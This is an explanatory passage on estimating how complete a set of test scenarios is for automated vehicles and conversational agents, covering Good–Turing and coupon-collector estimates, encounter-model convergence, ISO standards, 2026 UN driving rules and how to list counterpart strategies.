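Recorded data can give an idea of how much is missing from a list. The clue is the number of types that occurred exactly once. If N observations contain N₁ such types, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation is of a new type is

P(new type) ≈ N₁ / N.

If 10,000 recorded encounters include 30 types that occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 30/10,000, or 0.3%. This works because if we removed one encounter at random and treated it as the next to arrive, it would look new only if its type occurred nowhere else in the data, which is true of 30 of the 10,000.

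The standard error also depends on N₂, the number of types seen exactly twice. If N₂ is 10, the standard error is about √(30 + 2 × 10)/10,000, or 0.07 percentage points. New types can matter a great deal even if they make up only 0.3% of encounters. If an agent fails in one in ten of those encounters, they add 3 in 10,000 to its failure rate, three times the entire failure rate of the drone in the earlier example.

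The estimate assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same traffic as future ones. If a program cuts each recording into overlapping segments, an event that happened once may appear in two of them. N₁ then falls, and the data look more complete than they are. The formula also doesn't work on scenarios from a search program, because their frequencies reflect the search.

### How much driving would show every type

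Hauer and colleagues approach the same problem through the *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many random stickers a collector must buy to complete a set. Their method has three steps:

1. Sort recorded scenarios into types and calculate each type's share.
2. Add an imaginary undiscovered type with a small probability, and reduce the other shares to make room for it.
3. Draw scenarios at random until every type has appeared, repeat this many times, and note how many draws were enough in 95% or 99% of the repetitions.

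If the recordings contain more scenarios than that, and none is of a new type, the researchers consider the list complete down to the chosen probability. In one invented example, a developer has 50,000 highway scenarios of 45 types. Finding a type that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios with 99% probability takes 46,561 scenarios, so the data are sufficient. A type that occurs once in 100,000 would take 512,982 by the published calculation. (The correct figure is about 460,500, but 50,000 is far too few either way.)

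These are numbers of scenarios, not distances or times. If each lasted 30 seconds, 46,561 scenarios would take about 388 hours of driving.

When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the known ones, the answer depends almost entirely on that type's probability. For 95% probability, the requirement is then about 3 divided by the type's probability, the same as the bound for tests without a failure. Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of known types hardly matters. Roßberg and colleagues repeated the calculation with their highway categories and disagreed.

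| Probability of the imaginary type | Scenarios needed, 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The two results are compatible because dividing the data more finely creates very rare categories, which the collector must also find. Finding a category with a single scene among the 9,841 used for training would take about 29,500 draws, close to the figure for 128 categories. In the last row, the imaginary type is rarer than any category in the data, so the number of categories makes almost no difference.

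Whether the same recordings count as complete can depend on the choice of categories. The 9,841 scenes are enough for a type that occurs once in 1,000 scenes if there are 64 categories, but not if there are 128. These numbers also can't be converted into hours of real highway driving, because the researchers balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common.

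Hauer and colleagues warn that more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of mountains. The method also gives an upper limit only on how common any single missing type can be. A thousand missing types that each occur once in a million scenarios would together make up 1 in 1,000 scenarios. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for estimating a failure rate because it measures how common all the missing types are together.

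### What convergence shows

While building their correlated encounter model, Lincoln Laboratory's researchers tracked how much its probabilities changed as they added radar data. By the end of the nine months, the largest change in any probability table was less than 0.0001. This is good evidence that more data of the same kind would hardly have changed the estimates.

The aircraft encounter model defines an encounter as involving two aircraft and describes it with sixteen variables. Another ten years of radar data would make its probabilities more precise, but would not show that the researchers chose the right variables. The model would still never generate a third aircraft. It also would not generate encounters below 1,000 feet above the ground, which the researchers removed, or the effects of wind, which they assumed to be zero.

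A probability can also be stable because there are no data for it. The radar data contain no encounters in class B airspace above 29,000 feet. If a table has a row for that combination, each count in the row is just the 1 that the model adds to every count, so the row's probabilities are all equal and don't change as data are added to other rows. Testers should therefore check how many observations each row contains as well as how much its probabilities have changed.

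### Coverage in standards and regulation

Driving standards treat coverage as one part of a safety argument. ISO 34502, from 2022, is a general framework for scenario-based evaluation. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025) lists a newer standard in the series, ISO 34505, as current since June 2025. According to BSI, the newer standard's criteria for test cases include coverage of the system's requirements and operational domain, as well as each scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity.

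ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, concerns harm that results from a system's limitations rather than from broken parts. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a perception system that misses the car ahead because of glare. The standard distinguishes hazardous scenarios that developers know about from those they don't. Covering a list of scenarios can support only the argument about known ones. For unknown ones, developers need evidence such as the rate at which new types of scenario still appear in road tests.

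The UN adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Under the proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and present a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that simulators must meet credibility criteria and the car must drive at least as well as a competent human. WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

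According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told a UN meeting in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The 2022 EU regulation specifies minimum test scenarios for some functions, such as lane keeping. A fixed set of scenarios makes it easier to compare manufacturers, but they can tune their cars to it. A safety case is more flexible, but its value depends on whether the assessor questions both the coverage figure and the list of scenarios behind it.

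Operators can check that list directly by monitoring agents in service. If the Good–Turing estimate is 0.3%, at most about 30 of the next 10,000 encounters should be of new types. Finding 100 would mean that the recordings were unrepresentative or that traffic had changed.

### Strategies and conversations

Road layouts are easier to list than a counterpart's strategies, because maps show them and they change slowly. A strategy is a rule for responding to everything that has happened so far. Suppose a counterpart and the tested agent each choose between cooperating and defecting in each of ten rounds, and the counterpart can base each choice on the tested agent's earlier ones. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible histories, and a strategy picks one of two actions for each, so there are 2¹⁰²³ strategies, or about 10³⁰⁸.

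Most of these strategies differ only in situations that a given tested agent never creates. With an agent that always cooperates, the counterpart can produce at most 1,024 different sequences of choices. A different agent would reveal other differences, so a list that works well for one agent may work badly for another. Best-response diversity shortens the list by grouping partners that require the same behaviour from the agent, but it depends on which events the designer counts.

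It is hard to decide even whether two conversations are the same. A tester can measure how far apart two driving scenarios are because speeds and distances have units. In a flight booking, replacing "after noon" with "before noon" changes one word and makes a different flight correct, while a complete rewording may leave the correct flight unchanged. The Good–Turing estimate is close to 100% if two conversations count as the same type only when every word matches, because almost every type then occurs once, but it is close to zero if every request to change a flight counts as one type.

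People also invent new strategies. A fraudster whose trick stops working will try another, so future conversations may differ from the recorded ones in ways that the Good–Turing estimate and the coupon-collector calculation don't account for.

Testers can still list behaviours likely to affect the outcome, such as withholding a detail, changing a goal or losing patience. Five behaviours form ten pairs, or twenty if their order matters, which is few enough to test. Pairs are worth including because, in Shim and colleagues' tests, impatience and digressions together reduced one agent's performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. Reviewers can then read a random sample of real conversations and add any behaviour missing from the list.
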